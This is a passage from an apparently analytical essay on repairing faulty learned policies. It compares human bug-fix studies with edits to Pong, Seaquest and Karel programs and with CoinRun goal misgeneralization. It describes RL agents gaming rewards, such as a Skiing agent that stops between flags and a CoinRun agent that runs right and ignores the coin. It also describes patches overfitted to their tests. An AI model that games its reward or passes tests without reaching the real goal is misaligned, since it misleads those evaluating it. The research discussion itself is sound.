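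These figures probably overstate how often the first fix was wrong, since developers often split a single repair into several commits on purpose. An and colleagues give the example of a Mozilla "bug" that was really a request to build parts of the software in parallel. It had one commit in 2008 and two in November 2009, and only the last, made to repair a broken build, clearly corrected an earlier mistake. Reopening is also an imperfect sign that the first fix was wrong. Between 33% and 57.5% of the reopened bugs had just one commit, which An and colleagues attribute mostly to someone closing the report too early.

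All of this evidence is more than a decade old, and development practices have changed. But *Linux Kernel Bugs Hide for 2+ Years on Average*, published by It's FOSS, describes a more recent analysis that found incomplete fixes to be common in the Linux kernel. In 2024, for example, developers fixed a validation check in netfilter, the kernel's system for filtering network traffic, and a year later a security researcher found a way around the fix.

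### Twelve engineers and 27 bugs

Studies of released software can count only the mistakes that somebody noticed. Böhme and colleagues instead reviewed every patch in a controlled experiment. They recruited eleven professional software engineers and one researcher, from six countries, and gave them 27 real bugs from `find` and `grep`, two widely used command-line programs of 17,000 and 19,000 lines. None of the participants knew the code. Each bug came with a short report, the source code, a test that failed because of the bug, and a large suite of regression tests. Böhme and colleagues asked them to spend about 45 minutes on each bug, explaining its cause and writing a patch.

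The engineers in Böhme and colleagues' study submitted 290 patches. Of these, 282 (97%) passed the failing test, but two researchers judged just 182 (63%) correct. They rejected a patch only if they could give a reason. So at least 100 of the 282 patches that passed, or 35%, were wrong, which is slightly worse than the 14% to 33% for the repair agents that Su and colleagues tested. The comparison is rough and somewhat unfair to the engineers, because the agents' patches had passed the developers' whole test suites, while the 97% figure for the engineers refers to the failing test.

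Böhme and colleagues sorted the 108 incorrect patches by what was wrong with them:

- 60 broke something that had worked before.
- 22 left some inputs that still triggered the bug.
- 19 treated the symptom, for example by removing an assertion (a check that stops the program when something is wrong) so that it could no longer fail.
- 7 used an improper workaround, such as changing a third-party library.

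Many of the wrong patches, and probably more than half, came from people who had correctly identified the cause of the bug. On average, ten of the 12 participants gave essentially the same diagnosis, which Böhme and colleagues treat as correct. On that assumption, about 15% of the diagnoses were wrong, compared with 37% of the patches.

This result gives some reason to doubt that people who can read a policy will repair it properly. These engineers could read the code, usually understood why it failed, and had regression tests to run, yet more than half of their wrong patches damaged other behavior. A policy of a few dozen lines should be easier to patch safely than a program of 17,000 lines, but its editor still has to find out what else depends on the line being changed.

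### Four ways a human fix goes wrong

**The condition is too narrow.** The command `find -mtime -2` should list files less than two days old, and `+2` should list older ones. In one of the 27 bugs, `find` ignored the sign and listed files that were exactly two days old. A function read the sign and moved a pointer past it, so only the number was left for the next call. Correct patches restored the pointer after the first call or passed the function a copy. One incorrect patch restored it only when the sign was a minus. This fixed `-2`, the case in the failing test, but left `+2` broken, although the bug report had mentioned that `+` gave the same wrong result.

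**The fix misses related code.** Programs often contain several copies of the same logic, and it is easy to overlook one when fixing a bug. Yue, Meng and Wang (2017), in *A Characterization Study of Repeated Bug Fixes*, study bugs that require similar changes in several places. Pöhlmann and Juergens (2013), in *Revealing Missing Bug-Fixes in Code Clones in Large-Scale Code Bases*, note that fixes to duplicated code are often incomplete, and they built a method that searches a project's history for copies that a fix missed. Forgetting to change related code was also a typical cause of repeated fixes in the study that An and colleagues replicated.

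**The diagnosis is wrong, or the patch ignores it.** Four of the bugs Böhme and colleagues studied were very difficult to diagnose, and developers sometimes began with a mistaken hypothesis. One bug made `grep` crash far from where it had corrupted its memory. A programmer who looks only at the crash may add a check there without fixing the corruption. People who edit learned policies can make the same mistake, because an agent's visible error may follow from a choice it made many steps earlier.

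**The fix introduces a new fault.** Rhino, a JavaScript interpreter, lacked support for a method that programs can define to handle calls to methods that don't exist. Gu and colleagues trace the repair through three versions in three months. The first version's condition was too narrow and skipped tail calls, in which a function ends by calling another function. The programmer left a comment admitting to having "no idea" what to do about them. The second version handled tail calls but failed the regression tests, and the third worked. Such sequences can be longer. In *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, Xiao, Zheng and colleagues examine cases in which the fix for one regression accidentally causes another.

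Someone editing the parcel robot's policy could make any of these mistakes.

| Mistake | Example from software | Equivalent for the parcel robot |
|---|---|---|
| Condition too narrow | `find` handles `-2` but not `+2` | The exception patch corrects red boxes with office labels but not white boxes with lab labels |
| Sibling location missed | A bug remains in a second copy of the code | The policy also checks color in a separate branch for night deliveries, and the editor changes only the daytime branch |
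| Wrong diagnosis, or only the symptom treated | A patch removes the assertion that failed | The editor bars the robot from taking light boxes to the lab |
| New fault introduced | Rhino's second fix breaks other behavior | The color-blind patch sends a light red box with a lab label to the office, which the old policy got right |

Each robot patch in the table would correctly deliver the light red box from the revealing test if the box arrived during the day. The likelihood of each mistake depends on the kind of policy. Editors are especially likely to miss a sibling location in a decision tree, because the same comparison can appear in many branches. In a neural network, an editor has no simple way to list every part that contributes to a behavior.

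### What programmers know beyond the tests

A specification is the most obvious advantage. The student with the median function knew what a median was, so they could work out the right answer for inputs that no test covered. Many of Böhme and colleagues' participants doubted that tools would ever repair bugs like these reliably, and one of their main reasons was the lack of a complete specification. A policy editor may be in a fairly good position here, because the robot's designers can state its goal in a sentence, even though training failed to instill it. But they are less likely to have a written account of everything else the policy does well, such as how it gets through a crowded corridor, and they would need one to foresee regressions.

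Programmers can also look up why someone added a strange condition to the code, or ask its author. Yin and colleagues report that both the developers and the reviewers of incorrect fixes usually knew too little about the code. They also found that 27% of incorrect fixes came from developers who had never touched the files involved, though this doesn't prove that inexperience caused the mistakes without knowing how many *correct* fixes came from such developers. Everyone who patches a trained policy is just as unfamiliar with it. Nobody wrote the rule about red boxes, so no colleague can explain the reason for it. The nearest substitute is the training record, which would show that red boxes always had lab labels.

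Knowing what causes a fault helps a programmer choose where to make the change. A programmer who knows that the pointer in `find` has moved too far can see that the fault affects both plus and minus signs. Similarly, an editor who realized that the robot took a box to the wrong room because it ignores labels would see that it could misplace other boxes that nobody has tested yet. In Böhme and colleagues' experiment, though, programmers who explained a fault correctly often wrote an incorrect patch, so the editor would still have to test the patch on those other boxes.

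Repair tools have improved when researchers gave them similar information. Qi and colleagues describe Prophet, which learned the features of successful human patches from the histories of open-source projects. On the same set of defects, Prophet produced correct patches for 14 and GenProg for two. Another tool, CodePhage, repaired ten defects by copying working checks from other applications. Human programmers can also look at how a similar program handles the same case.

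Programmers do not always use what they know. *Incorrect bug fixes* lists tight deadlines and a narrow focus on the reported bug among the main reasons for bad fixes. Developers often don't check whether the same fix is needed elsewhere, and testers concentrate on showing that the fix works instead of looking for what it broke. Smith and colleagues add that people are prone to cognitive biases and, unlike repair tools, can become fixated on one solution. A programmer who is sure of the cause may also be less likely to look for evidence that the patch is wrong.

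## Replacing one variable in a Pong-playing program

Agents that learn to play Pong often track the opponent instead of the ball. Kohler and colleagues corrected this fault in a short Python program by replacing one variable with another. The patched program played the original game as well as before and passed the test that had exposed the fault. But removing the variable made the program almost certain to pass that test, so the result is weak evidence of how well the patch generalizes.

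In Pong, the agent moves a paddle up and down on the right side of the screen, and a built-in opponent does the same on the left. A player wins a point by getting the ball past the other's paddle, and the first to 21 points wins the game. The agent's score is its points minus the opponent's, so it ranges from −21 to 21.

### How the fault came to light

Delfosse and colleagues found the fault using agents called SCoBots (Successive Concept Bottleneck agents), which they designed so that a person could follow each step of a decision. The first step turns the screen into a list of objects with properties such as position and color. The second computes relations between objects, such as the vertical distance from a paddle to the ball. The third uses these relations to choose an action. A small neural network learns the third step, and an algorithm then converts that network into a decision tree.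 In these experiments, however, the object list came from the game's memory, so the agents did not have to recognize anything in an image.

The researchers traced the tree's decision in one Pong state and found that it depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and very little on the ball. This works because the opponent follows the ball's height with a small delay, so its paddle shows roughly where the ball is. They also suggest the paddle may have been the more reliable cue, since the ball flickers on the screen.

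Delfosse and colleagues measured how closely the two heights match by letting an agent play at random for 100,000 frames and recording the positions in every tenth frame. They found a correlation of 99.6%, which Kohler and colleagues give as 99.9%. The correlation is probably somewhat lower in games played by a trained agent, because it wins points by sending the ball where the opponent isn't, while a random agent loses nearly every point.

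Ordinary neural networks had the same fault, but importance maps, a common method of explaining their decisions, did not show it. These maps highlight the parts of an image that affect a network's choice, and here they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect for an agent that played properly. The fault became obvious when Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but left it in play, and the scores of the neural networks and SCoBots fell to about the level of random play.

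### An opponent that stands still

In a second test, called LazyEnemy, the opponent stands still after returning the ball until the agent hits it back. While the ball is on its way to the agent, the position of the opponent's paddle no longer indicates where the ball is.

*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml et al., 2024) creates such variants by overwriting the game's memory as it runs, because the source code of Atari games is not public. For LazyEnemy, the software compares the ball's position in successive steps. If the ball is moving toward the agent, the software puts the opponent's paddle back where it was when it hit the ball. Two memory cells hold the paddle's vertical position, but changing one has no effect because the game overwrites it at the next step.

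*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) tested six kinds of neural network agent trained only on the original game. The table gives their scores and those of human players who had practiced for 10 to 15 minutes. The last column applies the paper's measure of performance change, which is the share of a player's lead over random play that the player gains or loses.

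| Player | Original Pong | LazyEnemy | Change in lead over random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 | −86% |
| C51 | 5 | −13 | −70% |
| PPO | 18 | −15 | −85% |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 | −10% |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 | −93% |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 | −89% |
| Human novices | −15.2 | −12.2 | +55% |
| Random play | −20.6 | −20.6 | n/a |

These drops do not mean that LazyEnemy is a harder game. In the *HackAtari* experiments by Delfosse and colleagues, PPO agents trained on original Pong scored 16.0 on that game and −12.6 on LazyEnemy, while PPO agents trained on LazyEnemy scored 18.1 on it. The human scores support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence, because the novices lost heavily in both versions and the difference is within the margin of error.

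The fault isn't inevitable. IMPALA's score fell only a little on LazyEnemy, and Blüml and colleagues report that two PPO agents that saw the screen with its background masked out still scored about 12 on it. An agent's design and inputs seem to affect which cue it learns to rely on, even when the game and the reward are the same.

### From a network to a short program

INTERPRETER, the system that Kohler and colleagues built, arrives at its programs as follows:

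1. The network plays the game, and INTERPRETER records each state and the action the network chose.
2. INTERPRETER fits a decision tree that predicts the action from the state.
3. The tree plays the game. Its mistakes take it to states that the network would not have reached, so the network supplies the action it would have taken in each one. These examples join the data.
4. INTERPRETER fits a new tree to the enlarged data and repeats the process until it has ten trees, adding 10,000 steps of play each time. It keeps the tree that plays best.
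5. It converts that tree into Python and merges redundant branches.

The process takes a few minutes. Each condition in the tree compares a threshold with either a single quantity, such as the ball's height, or the difference between two quantities, such as the agent's height minus the ball's. Without the differences, the trees never came close to the networks' scores on the Atari games. INTERPRETER also discards quantities that never change, such as the horizontal positions of the paddles.

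Imitation can copy a network's faults along with its skill. If the network relies on the opponent's position, a tree that accurately predicts the network's actions will tend to rely on it too. The advantage of the tree is that a person can see this reliance in the code.

To find out how readable the programs are, Kohler and colleagues showed 19 machine learning practitioners Pong policies from INTERPRETER, SCoBots and two other methods. The participants rated how well they could understand each policy, how much they trusted it, and how easily they could correct it. INTERPRETER received the highest ratings. But the participants only gave their impressions, and did not have to find the fault or write a patch. The engineers in Böhme and colleagues' study often wrote incorrect patches even when they understood the bug.

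### The edit

Kohler and colleagues print a program that scored 15.5 on the original game. Rewritten in a more compact notation, it works like this:

```
if Player.y - Ball.y <= -0.59:
    if Ball.x <= -0.61:                move up
    elif Player.y - Ball.y <= -0.81:   move down
    else:                              stay
elif Ball.x <= 0.05:
    if Enemy.y <= 0.25:                move down
    else:                              move up
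elif Player.y - Ball.y > -0.43 and Ball.x - Ball.y > -0.20:

move up
else:                                  stay
```

The positions are normalized, meaning rescaled to a common range. The vertical position y is measured from the top of the screen, so a larger y is lower down.

The first half of the program applies when the agent's paddle is well above the ball. Otherwise, if the ball is roughly on the opponent's side (`Ball.x <= 0.05`), the action depends only on the opponent's height. If the ball is closer, the program compares the agent's paddle with the ball. Five of the six conditions involve the ball, and one involves the opponent.

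The edit replaces `Enemy.y` with `Ball.y` in that one condition:

```
    if Ball.y <= 0.25:                 move down
```

This edit changes the input to an existing rule and keeps the threshold and both actions, whereas the edit that Kohler and colleagues made to a program for the game Seaquest added a rule.

Suppose the opponent in LazyEnemy has returned the ball from low on the screen, at a height of 0.5, and stayed there while the ball has risen to −0.4. The ball is still on the opponent's side, at a horizontal position of −0.3, and the agent's paddle is at a height of 0.1.

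| Condition | Original program | Edited program |
|---|---|---|
| Is `Player.y - Ball.y` (here 0.5) at most −0.59? | no | no |
| Is `Ball.x` (here −0.3) at most 0.05? | yes | yes |
| Is the height at most 0.25? | `Enemy.y` is 0.5: no | `Ball.y` is −0.4: yes |
| Action | move up | move down |

In ordinary Pong, the opponent would have followed the ball up to about −0.4, and the original program would have moved down as well. The edited program therefore does in LazyEnemy what the original does in ordinary Pong.

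However, the ball in this example is above the agent's paddle, and the edited program moves the paddle down, away from the ball. The original rule is just as strange, because it does almost the opposite of following the opponent: it sends the paddle down when the opponent is high and up when the opponent is low.

This may be harmless, since the ball is still far away and the other conditions can bring the paddle back in time. It might even set up a better shot, or it might be a quirk that the tree picked up while imitating the network. An editor can find the suspicious variable by reading the program, but can't tell from that alone what the rule around it is for, and so can't be sure that `Ball.y` belongs there.

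Kohler and colleagues report that the edited program did as well as before on the original game and avoided the drop on LazyEnemy. They show these results in a chart but don't give exact scores in the text.

One would expect the first result from the correlation. If both heights are scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the gap between them has a standard deviation of √(2(1 − r)), where r is the correlation, or about 0.09 for r = 0.996. The two versions choose different actions only when one height is above 0.25 and the other is not, which seldom happens when the heights are so close. The edit therefore rarely has a chance to harm play in ordinary Pong, so good play there is weak evidence that the edit is right.

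### Hiding the opponent and retraining

Delfosse and colleagues corrected their SCoBots differently, by removing the opponent from the list of objects the agents could use and then retraining the agents. These "guided" agents scored 17.5 on the original game, compared with 17.2 for agents that could use the opponent's position. They could also play the version with an invisible opponent.

The color-blind patch for the parcel robot also hid a cue, but it failed because the robot came to rely on weight instead. In Pong, once the opponent is hidden, the agent can use only the ball and its own paddle, so it has no similar substitute. Hiding a cue is riskier in a game with dozens of objects, because several of them may be correlated with it.

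Training a SCoBot takes about eight hours, while editing the Python program takes seconds. Retraining lets every threshold adjust to the ball, but it also produces a new policy, which may differ from the old one in situations unrelated to the fault. The edit leaves the other five conditions unchanged but keeps a threshold that INTERPRETER set for the opponent's paddle. It also doesn't change the network behind the program, so running INTERPRETER on that network again might bring back `Enemy.y`.

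Both remedies take away the opponent's position, which a good player could use to aim. Delfosse and colleagues explain that their retrained agents manage without it by playing vertical shots that are hard for the opponent to reach. That works against the built-in opponent, but an agent that cannot see its opponent might do worse against a player that can reach those shots.

### How much passing LazyEnemy proves

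The best argument for the edit comes from reading the program. The faulty condition used the wrong variable, which the edited program does not use anywhere. If the ball and the agent's paddle are in the same places, moving the opponent cannot change the action. This is true in every possible state, including untested ones, and no finite number of games could establish it for a neural network. Kohler and colleagues also did not retrain the program, so it could not have picked up a new misleading cue. In this sense, they did remove the cause of the failure on LazyEnemy.

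But a program can ignore the opponent and still respond badly to the ball. LazyEnemy does little to test for this, because it is almost the same as ordinary Pong for the edited program. The opponent stands still only while the ball is traveling toward the agent, when the opponent can't affect the ball. After the agent hits the ball back, the opponent starts from wherever it stopped, which should make it slightly easier to beat. A program that ignores the opponent and plays ordinary Pong well should therefore do well on LazyEnemy too. The argument is even stronger for the retrained SCoBots when the opponent is invisible, because hiding the opponent doesn't change their input.

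LazyEnemy was also the test that revealed the fault, and Kohler and colleagues knew about it when they made the edit. By the definitions used for software patches, they have shown that the patch is plausible. It may well be correct, but these two tests aren't enough to show it.

The threshold is the most obvious thing left to test. If the normalization was separate for each object, 0.25 means a different screen height for the ball than for the opponent's paddle. The paddle also lags behind the ball, so a rule fitted to the paddle will switch slightly too early when it uses the ball instead. These differences seem too small to matter against the built-in opponent, but they could matter if the ball moved faster or came back at steeper angles. HackAtari's version of Pong with gravity could serve as a held-out test.

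This program was also unusually easy to edit because the wrong variable appeared only once. In a larger program, `Enemy.y` might appear in several branches, or inside a difference such as `Player.y - Enemy.y`. Replacing it with `Ball.y` in that difference would compare the player's position with the ball's instead of the opponent's, and the right threshold could be quite different.

### Simple changes to other Atari games

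By 2025, HackAtari had more than 224 variations of over 33 games. Blüml and colleagues used it to test whether agents could cope with changes that make a game easier or leave its difficulty about the same. For 15 games, each with one variation, 128 people practiced the original and then played both versions. Their average scores were higher on the variation in 13 of the games. The neural network agents' scores dropped sharply on most of them, and even IMPALA lost more than half its performance on ten.

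In Freeway, for example, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. When the researchers stopped all the cars, the average human score doubled from about 18 to 36. But DQN's score fell from 27 to 0 and PPO's from 31 to about 8, while IMPALA's rose from 33 to 35.

SCoBots with decision trees did better, losing less than 30% on nine of the 15 games. Color changes largely didn't affect agents that work from lists of objects, but most gameplay changes still caused large drops. Readable inputs therefore don't ensure that a policy will generalize, and a policy repaired for LazyEnemy could still fail when something else changes.

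A low score on a variation can have causes other than a wrong goal. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo has to climb to her joey while monkeys attack her. In the *HackAtari* experiments, PPO agents trained on the original game scored 0 when Delfosse and colleagues removed the monkeys and falling coconuts. But agents trained on that safer version also scored 0, so at least part of the problem was that they never learned to make the climb. Low scores on LazyEnemy are better evidence of a wrong goal because agents can learn to play that variation well.

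None of the agents that Blüml and colleagues tested was a program that someone had edited by hand. Testing one would be quick and easy, since the memory changes barely slow the games down and the Pong program is less than 20 lines long. They recommend testing agents on held-out variations, but warn that as HackAtari becomes popular, agents may overfit to its particular changes. Patches could overfit in the same way. If an editor adjusted the 0.25 threshold until the program coped with gravity, the gravity version would no longer be a held-out test.

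## Adding a rule to a policy: Seaquest and Karel

For Seaquest, another Atari game, Kohler and colleagues put a new rule in front of the whole program, whereas in Pong they had changed an existing condition. The share of cases in which the agent saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%. The repair is almost complete by that measure, but the aim of the game is to save as many divers as possible, and the new rule makes it hard to save more than one or two at a time.

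### What Seaquest asks for and what it pays for

The player steers a submarine, shoots sharks and enemy submarines, and picks up divers. Arcade History's *Seaquest [Model AX-022]* gives the object of the game as retrieving "as many treasure-divers as you can" before the oxygen runs out. Gym Library, which documents the version used in reinforcement learning, and JAXAtari's *Seaquest*, which documents a newer one, agree on most of the rules that matter here:

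- The submarine can carry six divers.
- Oxygen falls at a constant rate. The submarine has to surface for more, and it explodes if it surfaces too late.
- Surfacing with six divers earns bonus points for the oxygen left in the tank.
- Surfacing with one to five divers costs one of them, and surfacing with none costs a life.
- Touching an enemy destroys the submarine.

Each enemy is worth 20 points at first. Kohler and colleagues call this reward ill-defined because it gives points for killing enemies and, they write, not for saving divers. In the games they watched, both the network and the program fought sharks but failed to surface with the divers they had collected.

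This fault differs from the one in CoinRun, where the reward was right and the agent learned the wrong goal from it. In Seaquest, the reward departs from the goal in the manual, so an agent could do exactly what training rewarded and still neglect the divers. The game's score is therefore a poor test of whether a patch works. In Pong, a higher score meant better play in the intended sense, but a Seaquest patch could save more divers and lower the score, or save fewer and raise it.

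The reward only partly explains the agents' failure, though. A full load of divers earns points and raises the value of later enemies, and an agent that never surfaces runs out of oxygen and can no longer shoot. Delfosse and colleagues report an average Seaquest score of 837 for their neural network agents and 20,182 for a human player, so the agents were also far from maximizing the reward they were given. They seem to have both pursued the wrong goal and lacked skill.

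### A rule that overrides everything else

In the same compact notation as before, the edit looks like this:

```
if diver_0.x > 0:                  go up
otherwise:                         follow the original program
```

Of the original program's 14 comparisons, 12 involve a shark. Only two involve a diver, and both compare the diver's height with a shark's. Eleven of the program's 13 possible outcomes fire a torpedo.

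Kohler and colleagues don't explain what `diver_0` is. It could be a diver in the water or one already aboard, since the game displays an icon for each diver the submarine is carrying. If it were a diver in the water, the rule would send the submarine to the surface before it had picked anyone up, and the 98.5% would be hard to explain. The rule makes more sense if `diver_0` is the first diver aboard and `x` is above 0 whenever that diver's icon is on the screen. I assume this in the rest of the discussion.

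A rule in this position works like an early return, the kind of edit that the repair tool Kali used to switch off code. When the rule's condition holds, the original program has no effect, and otherwise the program chooses the same action as before. This makes the edit easy to review, because the program's choices can change only when a diver is aboard. The table covers the main situations of this kind, along with two in which the submarine is empty.

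| Situation | What the edited program does | What happens under the game's rules |
|---|---|---|
| No diver aboard, plenty of oxygen | Hunts sharks, as before | The submarine picks up a diver only if it happens to touch one |
| No diver aboard, oxygen almost gone | Hunts sharks, as before | The submarine explodes, or loses a life if it happens to surface |
| One diver aboard, plenty of oxygen | Goes up | The submarine loses that diver and earns no bonus |
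| One diver aboard, oxygen almost gone | Goes up | The submarine loses that diver but refills its tank |
| Three divers aboard | Goes up | The submarine loses one diver, and the rule still applies to the other two |
| Six divers aboard | Goes up | The submarine delivers a full load and earns the bonus |
| A diver aboard, an enemy in the way | Goes up without firing or steering | The submarine may hit the enemy |

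Surfacing is the best choice with six divers aboard, but the rule makes it very unlikely that the submarine will ever carry six. The submarine heads for the surface as soon as it has one diver, so it could collect the other five only by running into them on the way up.

The case with three divers could be worse. After the submarine surfaces, two divers are still aboard, so the program keeps choosing "up." If the rule works as printed, the submarine should stay at the surface, without hunting or rescuing, until something hits it or the game ends. That game would probably still count as a success in the headline figure.

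Kohler and colleagues don't define "saving" a diver, but their description suggests that it means bringing a diver to the surface. Under the game's rules, a submarine that surfaces with one diver loses that diver. The event that raised the figure to 98.5% may therefore be one that the game penalizes.

An added rule can choose between programs instead of overriding one. In Tennis, Kohler and colleagues could not match the original network with a single program. They extracted one program for play above the net and one for play below it, then added a rule that chooses between them according to which player is higher on the screen. The combination did better than single programs of 32 or 64 nodes. The Tennis rule always passes control to a program extracted for the current situation, whereas the Seaquest rule replaces a 32-node program with a single action.

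### What "at least one diver" leaves out

Kohler and colleagues noticed that the agent didn't bring divers to the surface, and they tested their edit by measuring how often the agent saved at least one. This checks for the symptom they had noticed, but the manual defines the goal by the number of divers saved. The edited agent saved at least one diver in 98.5% of games, so it averaged at least 0.985 divers per game. The figure doesn't show that the average was higher.

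For example, an agent that saves exactly one diver in every game would score 100% on this measure. An agent that saves 12 divers in nine games out of ten and none in the tenth would score only 90%, although it saves nearly 11 times as many divers.

Several other measures would help to show whether the rule was a real repair.

| Measure | What it would reveal | Reported? |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases with at least one diver saved | Whether the symptom has gone | Yes: 18.6% before, 98.5% after |
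| Divers saved per game | Progress toward the manual's goal | No |
| Full loads of six delivered | Whether the agent can do what the game rewards most | No |
| Survival time and causes of death | Collisions on the way up, lack of oxygen | No |
| Score | Whether the patch damaged the agent's hunting | No |

These measures would take little extra work to collect, since the researchers had to play the games anyway. Without them, the evidence shows only that a two-line edit made the agent bring up a diver nearly every time, which it seldom did before. It doesn't show that the agent now pursues the goal in the manual, and the rule itself gives good reason to doubt that it does.

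Delfosse and colleagues used a better measure for a similar fault in Kangaroo, where agents learned to punch monkeys on the bottom floor instead of climbing to the joey. They added a reward for moving toward the joey, retrained the agent, and measured how often it completed the level, which is the goal given in the manual. It did so 100% of the time. The game score also rose, from about 2,777 for agents without such guidance to 4,050.

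Their work on Skiing shows that an added incentive can also produce the wrong behavior. To get the agent to ski between pairs of flags, they first rewarded it according to its distance from the next two flags. The agent learned to stop between them. When they noticed this and added a reward for speed, the agent's average score improved to −6,530, compared with −23,004 for unguided agents and −4,336 for a human. If they had measured only whether the agent reached the first pair of flags, the version that stopped there would have looked like a success.

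### When the program lacks the information it needs

A better Seaquest rule would be to surface with six divers, or earlier if the oxygen is running low. The editor could probably write the first part by testing for a sixth diver instead of the first, but the second part requires the oxygen level.

The programs receive the x and y coordinates of objects on the screen, which wouldn't convey how much oxygen is left. Kohler and colleagues give this as an example of a limitation, since an agent can't learn to act on the oxygen level if its inputs omit it. A person editing the program faces the same limit. Suppose two situations have every object in the same place and three divers aboard, but the tank is full in one and almost empty in the other. A good player would stay down in the first and surface in the second. The program gets identical inputs in both, so it must choose the same action, and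 any edit that corrects one gets the other wrong.

More generally, let φ(s) be the inputs the program receives in state s. Every policy an editor can write then has the form f(φ(s)), and editing changes only f. If φ(s₁) = φ(s₂) but the two states call for different actions, no f gives the correct action in both. The parcel robot would have the same problem if it couldn't read labels.

Because oxygen falls at a constant rate, an editor could work around this by adding a variable that counts the steps since the submarine last surfaced and using it to estimate the oxygen left. But the program would then have to store the count from one step to the next, so the editor would be adding an input, not just rearranging the existing ones.

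The original edit may have been a sensible compromise, given the missing input. A rule that waited for six divers might leave the submarine underwater until it exploded, while surfacing with the first diver, as the edit does, refills the tank often. Comparing the two rules on divers saved per game would settle the question.

### Three people edit programs for Karel

The researchers who made the Seaquest edit had built the system themselves. *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tested whether outsiders could improve a learned program. Their system, LEAPS, writes programs for Karel, a simulated robot that moves around a grid and can pick up or put down markers. The programs use loops and if-statements, and can check whether the way is clear in front, to the left or right, and whether there is a marker on the current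 square.

LEAPS first learns to represent programs as points in a numerical space, using 50,000 random programs. For each task, it samples points from that space, turns them into programs, runs them, and moves its next sample toward those that earned the most reward. Some of the resulting programs solve their task completely, but others do poorly, and Trivedi and colleagues chose three tasks of the second kind for their editing study:

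- **TopOff.** Add a marker to every square in the bottom row that already has one, then finish in the last square. The reward counts correct placements up to the first mistake, with a bonus for finishing in the right place.
- **FourCorner.** Put a marker in each corner. Each corner is worth a quarter of the reward, but a marker anywhere else reduces the reward to zero.
- **Harvester.** Pick up all the markers on the grid. The reward is the fraction collected.

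The three participants had programming experience but didn't know the tasks or the language. For each task, they received the program with the median reward from five runs of LEAPS and had 30 minutes to understand and improve it. They could first make up to five edits, and then they started again with a limit of three. Adding, removing or changing a single action or control statement counted as one edit.

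| Task | Original reward | Up to three edits | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopOff | 0.86 | 0.95 (+10.5%) | 1.00 (+16.3%) |
| FourCorner | 0.25 | 0.75 (+200%) | 0.92 (+268%) |
| Harvester | 0.47 | 0.85 (+80.9%) | 0.89 (+89.4%) |
| Average increase | n/a | 97.1% | 125% |

The average percentage gains at the bottom depend heavily on FourCorner, where the original reward was so low that any gain is a large percentage increase. The average reward itself rises from 0.53 to 0.85 with three edits and 0.94 with five. These increases of about 61% and 78% are still large for half an hour's work. The editors also had practice before the three-edit trial, because they had already worked on the same program with the five-edit limit, and this improved their results.

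With only three editors, one person's result can change the average a lot. The FourCorner reward rises in steps of 0.25. Assuming every run started the same way, the reported mean of 0.75 and standard deviation of 0.35 are only possible if two editors reached 1.0 and the third stayed at 0.25. So the "200%" figure probably reflects two people who solved the task and one who made no progress within the three-edit limit.

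### Whether the editors had already seen the test

The interface showed the robot's movements, the reward for the current program, and the best reward so far. The editors could change a statement, check the reward, and try again until time ran out. Like the students in the introductory C course, they had a score to work toward, but they could also watch what the program did.

Trivedi and colleagues generally score programs by averaging over ten random starting states. They don't describe a separate set of starting states for the edited programs, so the results don't come from a held-out test. Marker positions in TopOff vary between runs, so the editors may not have seen some of the starting states used for scoring. But they still used the score to guide their edits, and keeping the best of many attempts favors programs that happened to get easy starting states.

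The task descriptions for FourCorner and Harvester mention no variation in the starting state, although a separate experiment did vary Harvester's markers. The Harvester rewards suggest that the editors always faced the same full grid, because the grid has 36 squares inside its walls and the rewards of 0.47 and 0.89 match 17 and 32 markers out of 36. All three editors ended at 0.89 with five edits. If the starting state never varied, they were writing a program for a single situation.

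One of the edited FourCorner programs shows what can go wrong. The original made about thirty turns on the spot and put down one marker. An editor replaced its ending with a loop, which in simplified notation reads:

```
repeat 4 times:
    repeat 9 times:    move
    put down a marker
    turn right
```

This earned the full reward because the corners of that grid are nine moves apart. On a larger grid, the robot would stop short of the corner, put its marker in the wrong place, and earn nothing. The editor could have written "while the way ahead is clear, move," which works on a grid of any size and takes the same number of edits. LEAPS found a FourCorner program with loops of that kind when Trivedi and colleagues allowed longer programs.

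The study asked the editor to raise the reward on that grid, and the editor did, so it is unfair to call the loop a mistake. Whether it counts as an overfitting patch depends on whether other grids matter. Trivedi and colleagues evidently thought they did, because they ran the unedited programs on a 100 × 100 grid. The average reward stayed at 0.45 for FourCorner but fell from 0.81 to 0.21 for TopOff and from 0.45 to 0 for Harvester. In another experiment, they let LEAPS search with only some of the possible marker layouts, then tested its programs on all of them. With 5% of the layouts, the TopOff reward was 0.67, compared with 0.81 with all of them.

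They report neither test for the edited programs. They could easily have adapted both by giving the editors a few marker layouts, keeping the rest for scoring, and running every finished program once on a larger grid. The faults also differ in kind from the one in Seaquest. The reward for each Karel task closely matches what the designers wanted, and the original programs were bad at earning it. The editors could tell from the score how far they still had to go, which an editor can't do when the reward is part of the problem.

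## Editing the inside of a neural network

The people who edited the Pong, Seaquest and Karel programs could read the rules they were changing, but nobody can read a neural network that way. Instead, people patch a network by changing its training, its weights, or its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. Training on more varied situations has produced agents with the right goal in simple games. In two experiments, direct edits changed what an agent did but did not correct its goal. The most thoroughly tested edits change facts in language models, and those that pass the usual tests often fail harder ones.

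### What the CoinRun agent was after

An agent that ignores the coin in CoinRun will still hit it fairly often, because the coin may lie on its route. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on correcting the fault, an agent trained with the coin always at the right-hand end got the coin in 59.13% of levels when it was placed elsewhere, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The difference could mean only that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues allowed for this by estimating how often an agent would hit a coin it could not see.

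To find out what the agent was pursuing instead, they also made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, which suggests that its goal was to move right rather than to reach the wall.

The critic, a part of the system that estimates future reward and guides training, gave its highest estimates when the agent was at the wall, and these were about the same whether or not a coin was visible. The critic and the policy had therefore learned different mistakes in the same training run. An engineer who looked only at the critic might have tried to make the agent ignore walls, but the agent would probably have kept running right.

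### Training on more varied levels

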